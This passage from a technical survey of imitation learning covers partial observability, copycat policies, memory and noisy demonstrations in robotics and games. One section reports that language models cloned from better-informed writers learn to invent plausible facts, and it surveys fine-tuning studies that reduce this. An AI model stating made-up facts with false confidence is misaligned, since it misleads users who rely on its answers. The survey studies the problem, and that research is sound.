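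The criterion covers a single decision, and *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends it to sequences. The criterion also applies only to matching the expert from demonstrations. In TunnelVision, a student can match the teacher's success rate, but it could not learn a policy that does so from recordings without turns.

Recording the rewards along with the actions may not solve the problem. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives a hockey example in which a player near the goal shoots only when healthy, and an injured player can't score. A coach who sees the player's position but not their health finds that half of all shots from close range go in. If the coach orders the player to shoot every time, only a quarter go in, because half of those shots now come from an injured player. The recorded rewards therefore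 overstate the value of shooting. An agent that learns from its own trials avoids this error, because it observes everything its own actions depended on. This is one reason to combine imitation with reinforcement learning instead of just adding rewards to the recordings.

### Blending imitation with reward

An expert that never looks for information can still be useful once the student has that information. In Car-Flag, a task used by Nguyen and colleagues, a car must reach a green flag that may be on the left or right. The car can observe which side the green flag is on only when it is near a blue flag. A privileged expert drives straight to the green flag. The student must visit the blue flag first, but after that the expert's advice is right.

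ADVISOR, which Luca Weihs and colleagues introduced in 2021, decides state by state how far to trust the expert. It trains an extra policy by imitation alone and checks how well that policy can match the expert in each state. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the main policy then minimizes

$$w(s)\, D(\pi_E, \pi) + (1 - w(s))\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha D(\pi_E,\, \pi_{\text{IL}})},$$

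where $D$ measures the difference between two policies' actions, $\pi_{\text{IL}}$ is the extra policy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss. If the extra policy can't match the expert, the weight on imitation falls and reward takes over. The cost is a second policy, which must be reasonably well trained before its weights mean much.

COSIL, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, turns disagreement with the expert into a penalty on the reward:

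$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha\, D(\pi_E(s_t), \pi(h_t))\big)\right].$$

Here $h_t$ is the student's history of observations and actions, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The student can incur the penalty while it gathers information and then return to the expert's behavior. The algorithm raises $\alpha$ when average disagreement is above a chosen target and lowers it when disagreement is below it. The right target depends on the task, and the researchers found it by grid search.

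Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. COSIL performed about as well as a version of ADVISOR on three and considerably better on the other three, including Car-Flag. Cloning first and then switching to reinforcement learning worked poorly, and performance dropped suddenly at the switch. On a real robot arm that had to discover which of two identical-looking blocks it could move, COSIL succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and ADVISOR in 6 of 10. Nguyen and colleagues expect similar rates in a larger sample.

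Combining imitation with a reward signal, as COSIL and ADVISOR do, can work worse than using just one of the two. In MiniGrid-Crossing, an agent crosses a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles. The expert sees the whole grid and the student sees only its surroundings, but their best paths are quite similar, which leaves almost no optimality gap for the reward signal to correct. Plain cloning outperformed both methods there.

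The opposite happened when the researchers changed a task in which a robot finger must find the larger of two bumps. They added a penalty of 100 for doing what the expert does, which is to settle on the larger bump without having visited the smaller one. Reinforcement learning alone then beat COSIL, and ADVISOR failed to learn at all. Blending therefore helps most when the expert's behavior is right for much, but not all, of the task. It also requires rewards and an expert that can supply an action in every state the student visits, which rules out most collections of human recordings.

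### Changing the teacher

Another approach leaves the student's objective unchanged and trains an expert that the student can copy. A2D (asymmetric DAgger) trains the expert and the student together, so it requires a trainable expert. Student-Informed Teacher Training (SITT) lowers the teacher's reward for actions that are hard for the student to imitate, so the teacher must balance task performance against ease of imitation.

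RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, limits what the teacher can act on and leaves its reward unchanged. Two neural networks, called encoders, turn the teacher's and the student's observations into codes of the same kind, and one policy acts on the codes. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The teacher acts in a simulator, which records both sets of observations at each moment.
2. Both encoders train so that two views of the same moment get nearly the same code and views of different moments get different codes.
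3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the teacher's codes, while the encoders stay fixed.

The student then uses the same policy with its own encoder. The teacher's code has to match one computed from the student's observations, which discourages it from containing anything the student can't see. In TunnelVision, a teacher whose code omits the cells beside it must itself turn to see them. In Corners, the researchers predicted the target from the teacher's initial code with 25.4% accuracy, where chance is 25%, but they could recover the agent's position, which the student also sees, every time.

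Without the third step, training for reward would put the hidden information back into the code. When this training could change the encoders, the teacher still solved nearly every episode of Corners and TunnelVision, but the student's success rate fell to 28% and 18%.

In CollectHealth, the first of two larger environments, the agent gathers five boxes in a room. The teacher receives the boxes' positions, and the student receives camera images from the agent's viewpoint. In the second, QuarterCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot runs as fast as it can. The teacher receives joint positions and speeds, while the student receives only the right half of each image. The table gives the student's results.

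| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth (boxes collected) | QuarterCheetah (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning on student observations | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

The unrestricted teacher used for cloning scored 100% in the first three environments and 2,187 in the fourth, QuarterCheetah. To check that missing information caused the failures, the researchers repeated the imitation methods with matched information. All of them then equaled the teacher in the first three environments and came close in QuarterCheetah, where cloning scored 2,113. The QuarterCheetah result is the most convincing because the student still worked from images and the check restored only the hidden half. In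 CollectHealth, the check replaced about 106,000 pixel values with 13 numbers, so it changed the input's dimension as well as its information. DAgger's 84% there also suggests that much of cloning's shortfall came from the student's own actions leading it into unfamiliar situations, not from the hidden positions alone.

The comparison is probably unfair to COSIL, because Mammadov and colleagues fixed its disagreement target at 0.5 throughout, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tuned it for each task. In QuarterCheetah, the unrestricted teacher and the student trained by reinforcement learning also used a lower learning rate than RAIL, because their training was otherwise unstable. Neither point affects the TunnelVision result, in which cloning fails on a task the student can solve. RAIL requires a simulator with rewards, paired observations, and a teacher trainable from scratch, so the teacher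 can't be a person who has already recorded the demonstrations.

Meher and colleagues changed the expert more simply, by withholding information from it. Their first expert receives the location of every target object. Their second sees a room's contents only as it explores and must predict from experience which unentered rooms are likely to contain targets. They trained a student on each expert's demonstrations, using the same robot navigation model, houses, step budgets and number of records. With 150 steps, the first expert finds 91.3% of the targets and the second 45.7%, but the first expert's student finds 28.3% and the second's 31.6%. The second expert's student also finds more targets with 400 steps (58.0% against 45.0%) and with 2,000 steps (72.7% against 65.5%).

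So the weaker expert produced the better student at every budget. The experts also plan differently, one object by object and the other room by room, so the difference in information may not explain the whole result, as the paper acknowledges. The students' 95% confidence intervals also overlap at each budget. Still, the result suggests that an expert's own return is a poor basis for choosing whom to imitate.

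### When distillation beats reinforcement learning

If a simulator supplies both rewards and hidden states, one can train a privileged expert and have a student imitate it (distillation), or train the student directly by reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues ask which works better when observations nearly reveal the state and the student doesn't need to seek out information.

In their theoretical model, each observation identifies the state with probability $1 - \delta$ and may be misleading otherwise. The student acts on the last $L$ observations and actions. If the environment is deterministic apart from its starting state and its observations, the student's uncertainty shrinks as the episode goes on, because nothing random happens to the state in between. For an interactive form of distillation with unlimited data, the loss in return compared with the expert is at most

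$$O(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and returns lie between 0 and 1. For small $\delta$, the second term shrinks quickly as $L$ grows. The first comes mainly from the early steps, when the student has seen little. Reinforcement learning has a similar guarantee without the first term, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with $L$.

If the environment is random, older observations may help little in identifying the current state. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the state is reshuffled at every step. The student risks confusing states at each step, however large $L$ is, and the gap between its trajectories and the expert's grows in proportion to $\delta H$, up to a limit. This result bounds how well the student can copy the expert, not how much reward it can earn. Reinforcement learning handles the same case easily because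 it only needs the best action given the current observation.

The tests of these predictions used simulated walking and running tasks with image observations. Without added randomness, plain cloning was competitive for a simple two-legged walker but fell short for a humanoid and a dog. DAgger did best on all three and learned faster than reinforcement learning. When random noise was added to the humanoid's and dog's movements, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger as the noise increased. More frames did not help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

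Song and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing the expert. Images don't give the student enough information to reliably tell similar states apart. When the researchers trained a network to predict the state from recent images, the largest errors were mostly in how fast the limbs were rotating, while most joint angles were easy to predict. This ambiguity does little harm if the expert acts similarly in similar states. To encourage this, they trained the expert with more movement noise than it would face later, which favors actions that still work when carried out slightly wrong.

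In an environment with a noise level of 0.2, experts trained with more noise than that were better to imitate than an expert trained at exactly 0.2. They were easier to predict, and their students earned substantially more reward for the humanoid and slightly more for the dog. When the student's environment had no noise, the ordinary expert was best. Distillation therefore looks like the better choice when recent observations nearly determine the state and there is little randomness, and a smoother expert can widen these conditions somewhat. These results don't cover tasks like TunnelVision, which Song and colleagues leave for future work.

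### Demonstrators who know more than a language model

People who write example answers for a language model know things that the model doesn't. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that imitating them teaches the model to make things up. People who know when a scientist was born state the year, so a model that has learned to answer as they do will pick a plausible year when it is unsure and state it just as plainly. Sampling from the experts' average behavior amounts to guessing the missing fact and then acting as if one had observed it. Saying "I don't know" or looking the fact up would be like turning one's head in TunnelVision, but well-informed writers rarely do either.

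Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators may learn to ask questions whose answers it already has. According to the essay, the mismatch can also arise without hidden inputs. If the demonstrator is better than the model at mental arithmetic, for example, the model will learn to use a calculator too rarely.

Error on a fixed fact, such as a scientist's birth year, counts as fitting error rather than missing information in the sense of the previous section, because the correct answer is always the same and enough training on it would remove the error. But a model that hasn't learned the fact is in much the same position as a student that can't see it. Training on other scientists' birth years teaches the model what form the answer takes, but not the answer itself.

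Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured the effect by removing such facts from the training answers. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and 3,468 human-written conversations. A second model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The researchers asked the base model each question twice and counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of these claims passed. The second model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

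When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its checkable claims. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its checkable claims. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims, calculated from these percentages, fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the model trained on the original answers had made things up.

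The rewritten data contained refusals, so the model may partly have learned to refuse more often in general. But refusals don't seem to explain all of the improvement, because another method in the same comparison, which deleted claims to which the base model assigned a low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with only 3 refusals. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found a related effect, in which training on text that a model had both generated and classified as true often produced more accurate output than training on accurate reference text.

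Forgetting could also explain these results. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, find that learning new facts damages a model's memory of similar old ones. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about a place with a code for a name did no such damage. The essay's explanation is instead that the model learns to bluff. Removing unfamiliar claims from the training data would reduce both problems, so the improvement that Becker and colleagues measured does not show how much each contributes.

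The teacher's advantage can also come from seeing more than the student, as it does for the robots. In self-distillation, a language model learns from a copy of itself that receives extra help, such as a worked solution to the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this method, reports an experiment in which such help improved models trained simply to follow instructions but reduced the performance of models that reason at length before answering by up to 17% in relative terms. According to the review, help is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

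## Observation histories: memory as a remedy and as a trap

Some of what an imitator cannot see now, it could see earlier. One frame shows where a ball is, and two frames show how fast it is moving. A cyclist who has disappeared behind a truck was in view a second ago. An imitator that also receives its last $k$ frames can therefore recover part of the hidden state without a new sensor. (In this section, $o_t$ is a single frame and $h_t = (o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t)$ is the history.)

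History lowers the floor of the log loss by the information that the earlier frames add about the expert's action:

$$H(A_t \mid O_t) - H(A_t \mid O_{t-k}, \dots, O_t) = I(A_t; O_{t-k}, \dots, O_{t-1} \mid O_t) \geq 0.$$

In the earlier example of an unseen object on the left or right, one signal that was correct 80% of the time gave a floor of 0.573 nats and a best possible success rate of 80%. If the imitator's input also includes two earlier, equally accurate signals with independent errors, the floor falls to 0.458 nats, and following the majority succeeds 89.6% of the time. As the history grows, the floor approaches the 0.325 nats due to expert noise.

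### NetHack and Atari

In the dungeon game NetHack, useful information can lie thousands of steps back. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) cloned AutoAscend, a hand-written program that was then the best automated NetHack player. AutoAscend keeps extensive records of the past, so the current screen alone often does not determine its next move. The clone's held-out loss fell considerably as they lengthened its context to 4,096 steps, but only marginally beyond that. It fell further when they gave the clone the player's inventory, which AutoAscend uses and earlier clones usually lacked.

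The researchers also trained clones of many sizes and fitted the lowest held-out loss as a function of the computation $C$ spent on training:

$$L_{\text{opt}} = a_L C^{\gamma} + b_L, \qquad \gamma < 0.$$

The constant $b_L$ is an apparent error floor, the loss that the fit predicts for unlimited computation. The curve alone can't show how much of this loss comes from each of three possible sources: expert noise, information missing from the clone's inputs, and behavior that this family of networks can't represent.

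The best clone scored 7,784 points, a record at the time for learning from NetHack recordings alone, but the games in the dataset averaged 17,274. Tuyls and colleagues projected that more computation would not close this gap and named partial observability as one possible reason.

They also cloned experts in eight Atari games, where the screen shows nearly everything that matters. The clones matched the expert's average score in every game except Space Invaders, where they had not been trained with enough computation. This contrast fits the idea that partial observability causes the error, but doesn't prove it, because the experts also differed. The Atari experts were neural networks much like their clones, whereas AutoAscend is a program full of explicit rules, which may be harder for a network to represent.

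In NetHack, among clones trained with different amounts of computation, those with lower loss also scored higher. But when the researchers varied context length, they reported only the loss, and in other tasks a longer history has lowered the loss while making the policy worse.

### Copying the last action

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away. At 30 frames a second, the driver's action changes in only one of about 900 frames. A policy that always repeats the last action therefore makes one mistake on the recording and does equally well on held-out recordings, but it never moves when it drives the car itself.

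Wen and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals the previous action. The history can reveal that action even if the policy doesn't receive past actions as input, because two frames can show which way a limb has just moved. Several earlier driving projects had reported that policies given a single frame drove better than policies given a history, even though the history improved the fit to held-out demonstrations.

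To test the explanation, the researchers used six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They hid velocities and external forces from the imitator and trained it on two successive frames. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone, which should be hard if the policy responds to the world. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with about 3 to 38 times less squared error. Across tasks, clones that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some clones of a running robot never started to move, much like the arm in Cowling's experiments that stayed in its rest position.

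Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough condition for when training favors copying. Let $\epsilon_{\text{CP}}$ be the share of changepoints, the frames in which past actions do not predict the expert's next action. If copying has an error of 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere, then it has a lower imitation loss than the reward-optimal imitator whenever

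$$L(\pi_{\text{reward}}) > \epsilon_{\text{CP}}.$$

At the traffic light, the driver might take 0.7 seconds (21 frames) to react. A policy that sets off the moment the light turns green differs from the driver in all 21 frames, while the copying policy differs in only one. The paper adds that high-dimensional observations and noisy demonstrations raise the left side of the inequality, a claim discussed in later sections.

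The condition does not make copying the best predictor. A policy that waits exactly 0.7 seconds after the light changes would match this driver in every frame and also get through the junction. But copying is much easier to learn, because the waiting policy has to find the light in the image and learn the delay. Learning both removes only one error in 900 frames.

### Remedies that need only recordings

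The 2020 paper's remedy removes traces of the previous action from inside the network. An encoder turns the history into a summary $e_t$, from which the policy predicts the action $a_t$. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the summary, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Since successive actions are alike, erasing everything about $a_{t-1}$ would also erase much of the information needed to predict $a_t$. The adversary therefore receives $a_t$ as well, so that the encoder maximizes $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$ and can keep the information the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the summary carries.

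| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, adversarial training | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The table shows average reward per episode. DAgger used 1,000 expert queries in most tasks and 500,000 for the humanoid. A second frame helped plain cloning in five of the six tasks, so memory was useful even to policies that copied. Adversarial training helped in all six. DAgger came close to the expert's reward in four tasks, which suggests that hidden information explains little of the clone's shortfall there.

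In Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the extra penalty had a held-out squared error of 0.0095, more than ten times plain cloning's 0.0009, yet it earned 683 points to plain cloning's 293. The traces it discarded help a policy predict the expert's actions but harm its performance when it acts. The method did not significantly improve performance when the input was images.

Keyframe weighting, the remedy from the 2021 paper, changes the loss instead. A small network first learns to predict each expert action from past actions alone. Frames where it predicts badly are probably changepoints, and they get more weight when the policy trains, so copying past actions raises the loss more. The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on its busiest standard benchmark. The expert is a program with access to the simulator's state, and the table shows the share of test drives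 completed.

| Driving policy | Speed reading provided | Speed reading withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| History | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, adversarial training | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| History, keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |

If the policy receives the car's speed, past frames add little useful information and mostly make it more likely to copy the previous action. Without the speed reading, the benefit of past frames outweighs the harm from copying. Keyframe weighting helped in both cases, but with the speed reading it only restored performance to that of a policy that sees a single frame.

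Because the expert is a program, the researchers could also measure $L_{\text{own}}$, the error in situations that the imitator itself reaches. Keyframe weighting reduced this error from 0.11 to 0.07 with the speed reading and from 0.40 to 0.16 without it. Without the reading, keyframe weighting also achieved a lower unweighted loss on the training data than plain training did. Plain training minimizes that loss directly, so part of its problem was poor optimization. The paper acknowledges that a frame with a mislabeled or random action also looks like a changepoint, so the method could give the most weight to the least reliable parts of noisy demonstrations.

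In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, replaced the adversary with a penalty that can be computed directly from a batch of data. They want the imitator's action $A^I_t$ to depend on the expert's previous action only through what that action has in common with the expert's current one:

$$A^I_t \perp A^E_{t-1} \mid A^E_t.$$

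The penalty measures how far the network's summary of the history departs from this kind of independence. With scores scaled so that the expert gets about 100, the penalty raised the score on Walker2d with two frames from 53.0 to 79.8 and on lane following in CARLA from 52.5 to 72.9. The adversarial method reached 63.1 and 57.1 on these tasks. In the ant task with four frames, the penalty made almost no difference (64.6 against 64.4). Keyframe weighting did well at lane following (66.6) but had a lower average score than plain cloning in seven of the eight settings with simulated bodies.

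These scores somewhat overstate the performance of the penalty and the adversarial method, because the researchers tried several strengths for each and kept the one that scored best in the environment. Someone with only recordings cannot do this, and Seo and colleagues say that choosing the strength offline remains unsolved. The best strength is also not the one that removes the most dependence. This makes sense when the expert is noisy, because the current action then gives imperfect information about the state, and the previous action adds a little more. A perfect imitator responds to the state, so it would also violate the independence condition.

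### When the expert's past is better evidence than the imitator's

Seo and colleagues assume that the history contains everything the expert acts on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied experts that know something the history reveals only gradually, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). This hidden fact, which they call the context, stays fixed throughout an episode. In this setting, an imitator can repeat its first mistake indefinitely even if it predicts the expert's actions as well as possible.

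In an example task, one of five levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time, and otherwise pulls a random wrong lever. After each pull, a light indicates whether the lever was correct, but the light is wrong 30% of the time. The imitator's inputs are the pulls and the lights.

Let $c$ be the correct lever, $a_i$ the $i$-th pull and $f_i$ the light that follows. When the expert has made the pulls, Bayes' rule gives

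$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\, p(f_i \mid a_i, c).$$

The factor $\pi_E(a_i \mid c)$ belongs there because the expert knew $c$, which makes each of its pulls a strong clue. The imitator's own pulls are no such clue. It chose them without knowing $c$, so only the lights count:

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} p(f_i \mid a_i, c).$$

Cloning learns the first formula because all its training histories come from the expert. Suppose the imitator pulls lever 1 at random and the light signals a mistake. The probability that lever 1 is correct is 9.7% by the second formula but 63% by the first. The first formula counts the pull as an expert's, and an expert is 16 times as likely to pull lever 1 if it is correct (probability 0.8) as if it isn't (0.05), which outweighs the evidence from the light. If the imitator pulls lever 1 again and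 gets another warning, the probability by the first formula rises to 92%. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, the offline learner was still correct only 20% of the time after 2,000 pulls, the same as chance, while a learner that used the second formula reached the expert's 80%.

The first formula is exactly right on the expert's own histories, so a policy that uses it has no fitting error, and a larger network or more demonstrations would not help. The shortcut at the traffic light is a different problem, because there a better predictor would also have driven better.

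Learning from the imitator's own rollouts (runs in which it acts for itself) corrects the mistake by changing which histories appear in training. Suppose the imitator pulls levers while the expert states at each step which lever it would pull. The data now contain many histories in which the imitator pulls the wrong lever, a warning light comes on, and the expert then names a different lever. The imitator learns from these histories to infer the context from the lights rather than from its own pulls, which carry no information about it.

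Swamy and colleagues prove a general version. For learning from rollouts, the average reward lost per step in a very long episode depends only on the error that remains late in the episode, multiplied by the reward the expert loses in recovering from a mistake. For offline cloning, their bound adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the early ones that the imitator could hardly avoid. They also construct tasks in which offline cloning does as badly as this bound suggests.

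The guarantee requires that mistakes be recoverable and that the history eventually reveal the context. Every pull of a lever produces some evidence about the context, but in TunnelVision, evidence about the neighboring cells came only from turns that the expert never recommended, so even DAgger failed.

The researchers found the same pattern with simulated runners that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. In one task, the imitator observed only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding five steps of history lowered the return of plain cloning. The added history did not sharply lower DAgger's return, and it reduced DAgger's error in situations that DAgger's own policy had reached. Swamy and colleagues conclude that offline remedies for copying are unlikely to have strong guarantees. But for many real tasks, only offline remedies are available, because querying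 an expert during the robot's own attempts is too slow or dangerous.

### Longer histories in current robot policies

Recent robot policies plan a chunk of future actions at once, and many handle histories better than the older results suggest. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained close to 200 policies with histories of up to 92 steps. In one task, a robot pushes a block to the center of a table, moves away, and then pushes the block back to its starting position, which the current image doesn't show.

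Although this task requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than policies with short ones when trained on half the usual number of demonstrations. With the usual number or twice as many, they did better. Their failures were usually in pushing the block. When they managed to push it out and back, they mostly returned it to the right place. The researchers suspect overfitting, which is estimation error in the loss split. With few demonstrations, training one policy on a mixture of history lengths improved results by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task. A common transformer architecture often failed with long histories but another design did not, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism.

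This is consistent with the lever example, where the robot saw the block's starting position itself and did not need to infer what the expert knew from the expert's actions. Still, more data does not always solve the problem. A later section describes 2026 experiments in which history lowered the loss but reduced success even with unlimited demonstrations.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the remaining problem to training data that covers too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert demonstrations contain few of the mistakes common in a robot's own history. In one of their simulated tasks, the policy must enter a fixed seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change in each episode, so it must know how many buttons it has already pressed. A policy trained to plan 50 actions at a time tracked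 this number better in its own attempts than one trained to plan 10.

The researchers then explicitly trained the policy to predict the number of presses. This made its count more accurate on held-out expert recordings but reduced its success rate from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the count from features that were reliable only in the expert's histories.

As a remedy, they use a separate vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as the presses, and show the policy only those. A robot that fumbles three times before a press then receives much the same input as an expert that presses at once. On four real-robot tasks, this raised success rates by 70% over the best alternative. However, somebody must define what counts as a key moment for each new task.

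### How little memory is enough

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, work out the smallest memory with which a policy can reproduce a given expert. They assume that the history determines the expert's action probabilities, which rules out private information of the kind in the lever example. They call two histories compatible if:

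- the current observation and the expert's action probabilities are the same in both, and
- the histories remain compatible after any action and observation that could follow both.

Compatible histories can share a memory state. If compatibility divides the histories into non-overlapping groups $\Gamma_t$, the least memory needed at step $t$ is $H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t)$, which Li and colleagues measure in bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). If the groups overlap, finding the minimum requires a search over possible groupings.

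For example, a robot briefly sees which of two sides of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in, and then waits. While it waits, the expert's action is the same in all four cases, so the robot needs no memory to choose its current action, but it must remember 2 bits for later, one for the side and one for the slot. After the grasp it needs only the slot bit, and after the placement it needs neither. If the correct slot will be visible again before the robot has to use it, the robot doesn't need to remember the slot.

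How much memory a policy needs depends on how the expert uses a hidden fact, not on how many values the fact can take. In another task, an object had one of up to 512 masses, which affected the arm's motion but never the expert's choice of action. Imitating the expert therefore required no memory during the grasp, and a policy trained with a penalty on memory stored 0.03 bits. When the researchers also trained a similar policy to identify the mass, it stored up to 8.71 bits.

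Learning the right memory through training is harder than defining it. In the grasp-and-place task with a 20-step wait, ordinary cloning with a compact memory rarely learned to keep both facts. Even with longer training or gradually increasing difficulty, at most 1 run in 8 did so from state inputs. The history contained the necessary information, since a network with access to all of it made the right decisions.

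An extra training target helped. At each step, the policy also had to predict, from its memory and current observation, what the expert would do at a random later time. This rewards the policy for storing a fact long before the fact affects an action. With this target, 36 of 40 runs from state inputs learned a sufficient memory, across several waiting times and tasks. When the inputs were images plus signals for the initial cue and the phase of the task, the target raised the number of runs that learned a sufficient memory from 1 of 16 to 13 of 16, and the average success rate from 14% to 65%. Imprecise control accounted for some of the remaining failures.

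Training the policy to predict the future also rewards it for remembering details that the expert's choices don't depend on. When this extra target stayed on throughout training, policies with image inputs still held about 2 bits after the grasp, when they needed 1. Phasing it out toward the end brought this down to 1.13 bits. Spare memory capacity also helped. On a task that needs eight memory states, 23 of 24 runs succeeded with twenty-four states, while none of 24 succeeded with exactly eight. Long delays remain difficult. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 runs learned to hold two or three bits.

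## Noisy demonstrations

If an imitator can see and remember everything the expert acts on, the error floor comes only from expert noise. We assume such an imitator, and an expert who intends the best action $a^*(s)$ in every state $s$. The recorded action $A$ sometimes differs from $a^*(s)$.

With unlimited recordings and a flexible enough policy class, cloning converges to the average recorded action, $\mathbb{E}[A \mid s]$, under squared error and to the whole distribution of recorded actions, $p(a \mid s)$, under log loss. The reward-optimal action is $a^*(s)$. Whether the average or the most likely recorded action matches $a^*(s)$ depends more on the pattern of the errors in the demonstrations than on their size.

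### What cloning learns from each kind of noise

A trembling hand adds independent noise with mean zero, so the average recorded action is the intended one, and the intended action minimizes expected squared error. A policy trained with log loss learns the tremor as well and reproduces it when sampling actions, but acting on the mean of the policy's distribution removes it. The tremor also pushes the robot into slightly different states, but this doesn't change the target, because the next tremor is independent of the state that the last one led to.

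Pressing a wrong button is different. Suppose that with probability $\eta$ the expert's action comes from some other distribution $\nu$. If a driver means to steer at 0.2 but in 10% of frames jerks the wheel to −1, the average is 0.08, which is neither the intended action nor the mistake. The most likely action works better here. The intended action has probability at least $1-\eta$, and any other action has probability at most $\eta\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest probability that $\nu$ gives to a single action. The most likely action is therefore the intended one whenever

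$$\eta(1+\rho) < 1.$$

If the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over ten buttons ($\rho = 0.1$), this holds even at an error rate of $\eta = 0.8$. If every mistake hits the same wrong button ($\rho = 1$), it holds only for $\eta < 0.5$.

A consistent bias, such as one from a badly calibrated joystick, shifts every recorded action by $b(s)$. Averaging removes variation around the mean but not the bias, which shifts the mean and the most likely action equally. No method can find the bias from the recordings alone, because an expert who intends $a^*$ and always errs by $b(s)$ produces the same data as one who intends $a^* + b(s)$. If bias is the only error, the error floor is zero and the clone can fit the data perfectly while doing the task wrong. Correcting the bias requires outside information, such as a calibration test or a reward.

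Datasets also mix demonstrators of different skill. Cloning learns a mixture of their policies, weighted in each state by each person's share of the recordings there. Taking the most likely action is the majority vote described earlier, which cannot remove mistakes that most demonstrators share.

| Expert noise | Squared error converges to | Log loss converges to | What recovers $a^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
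| Independent, zero mean | $a^*$ | $a^*$ with the noise around it | the average |
| Occasional wrong actions | $(1-\eta)a^* + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[a]$ | $a^*$ mixed with $\nu$ | the most likely action, if $\eta(1+\rho)<1$ |
| Consistent bias | $a^* + b$ | $a^* + b$ | nothing in the recordings |
| Correlated over time | $a^*$ plus the average noise in that state | a distribution with the same shift | earlier states, under some conditions |
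| Mixed skill | weighted average of the demonstrators | weighted mixture of the demonstrators | the most likely action, if the right action has the most votes |

### Noise that lasts more than one step

Wind that pushes a drone off course now will probably still be blowing a moment later. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, model this as

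$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1},$$

where each gust $u$ affects two successive actions. The gust $u_{t-1}$ helped to push the drone into its present state $s_t$, and it is also part of the present action. Cloning sees that the drone is left of its line and moving further left, and partly attributes the movement to the pilot.

A simple case shows how large the error can be. Let $s_t$ be the drone's distance from the line, let each action move it by $a_t$, and let the pilot intend the correction $-k s_t$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. If the gusts are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the drone's position has variance $2\sigma^2/k$. The slope that least squares finds is then

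$$-k + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u_{t-1}, s_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_t)} = -k + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2/k} = -\frac{k}{2}.$$

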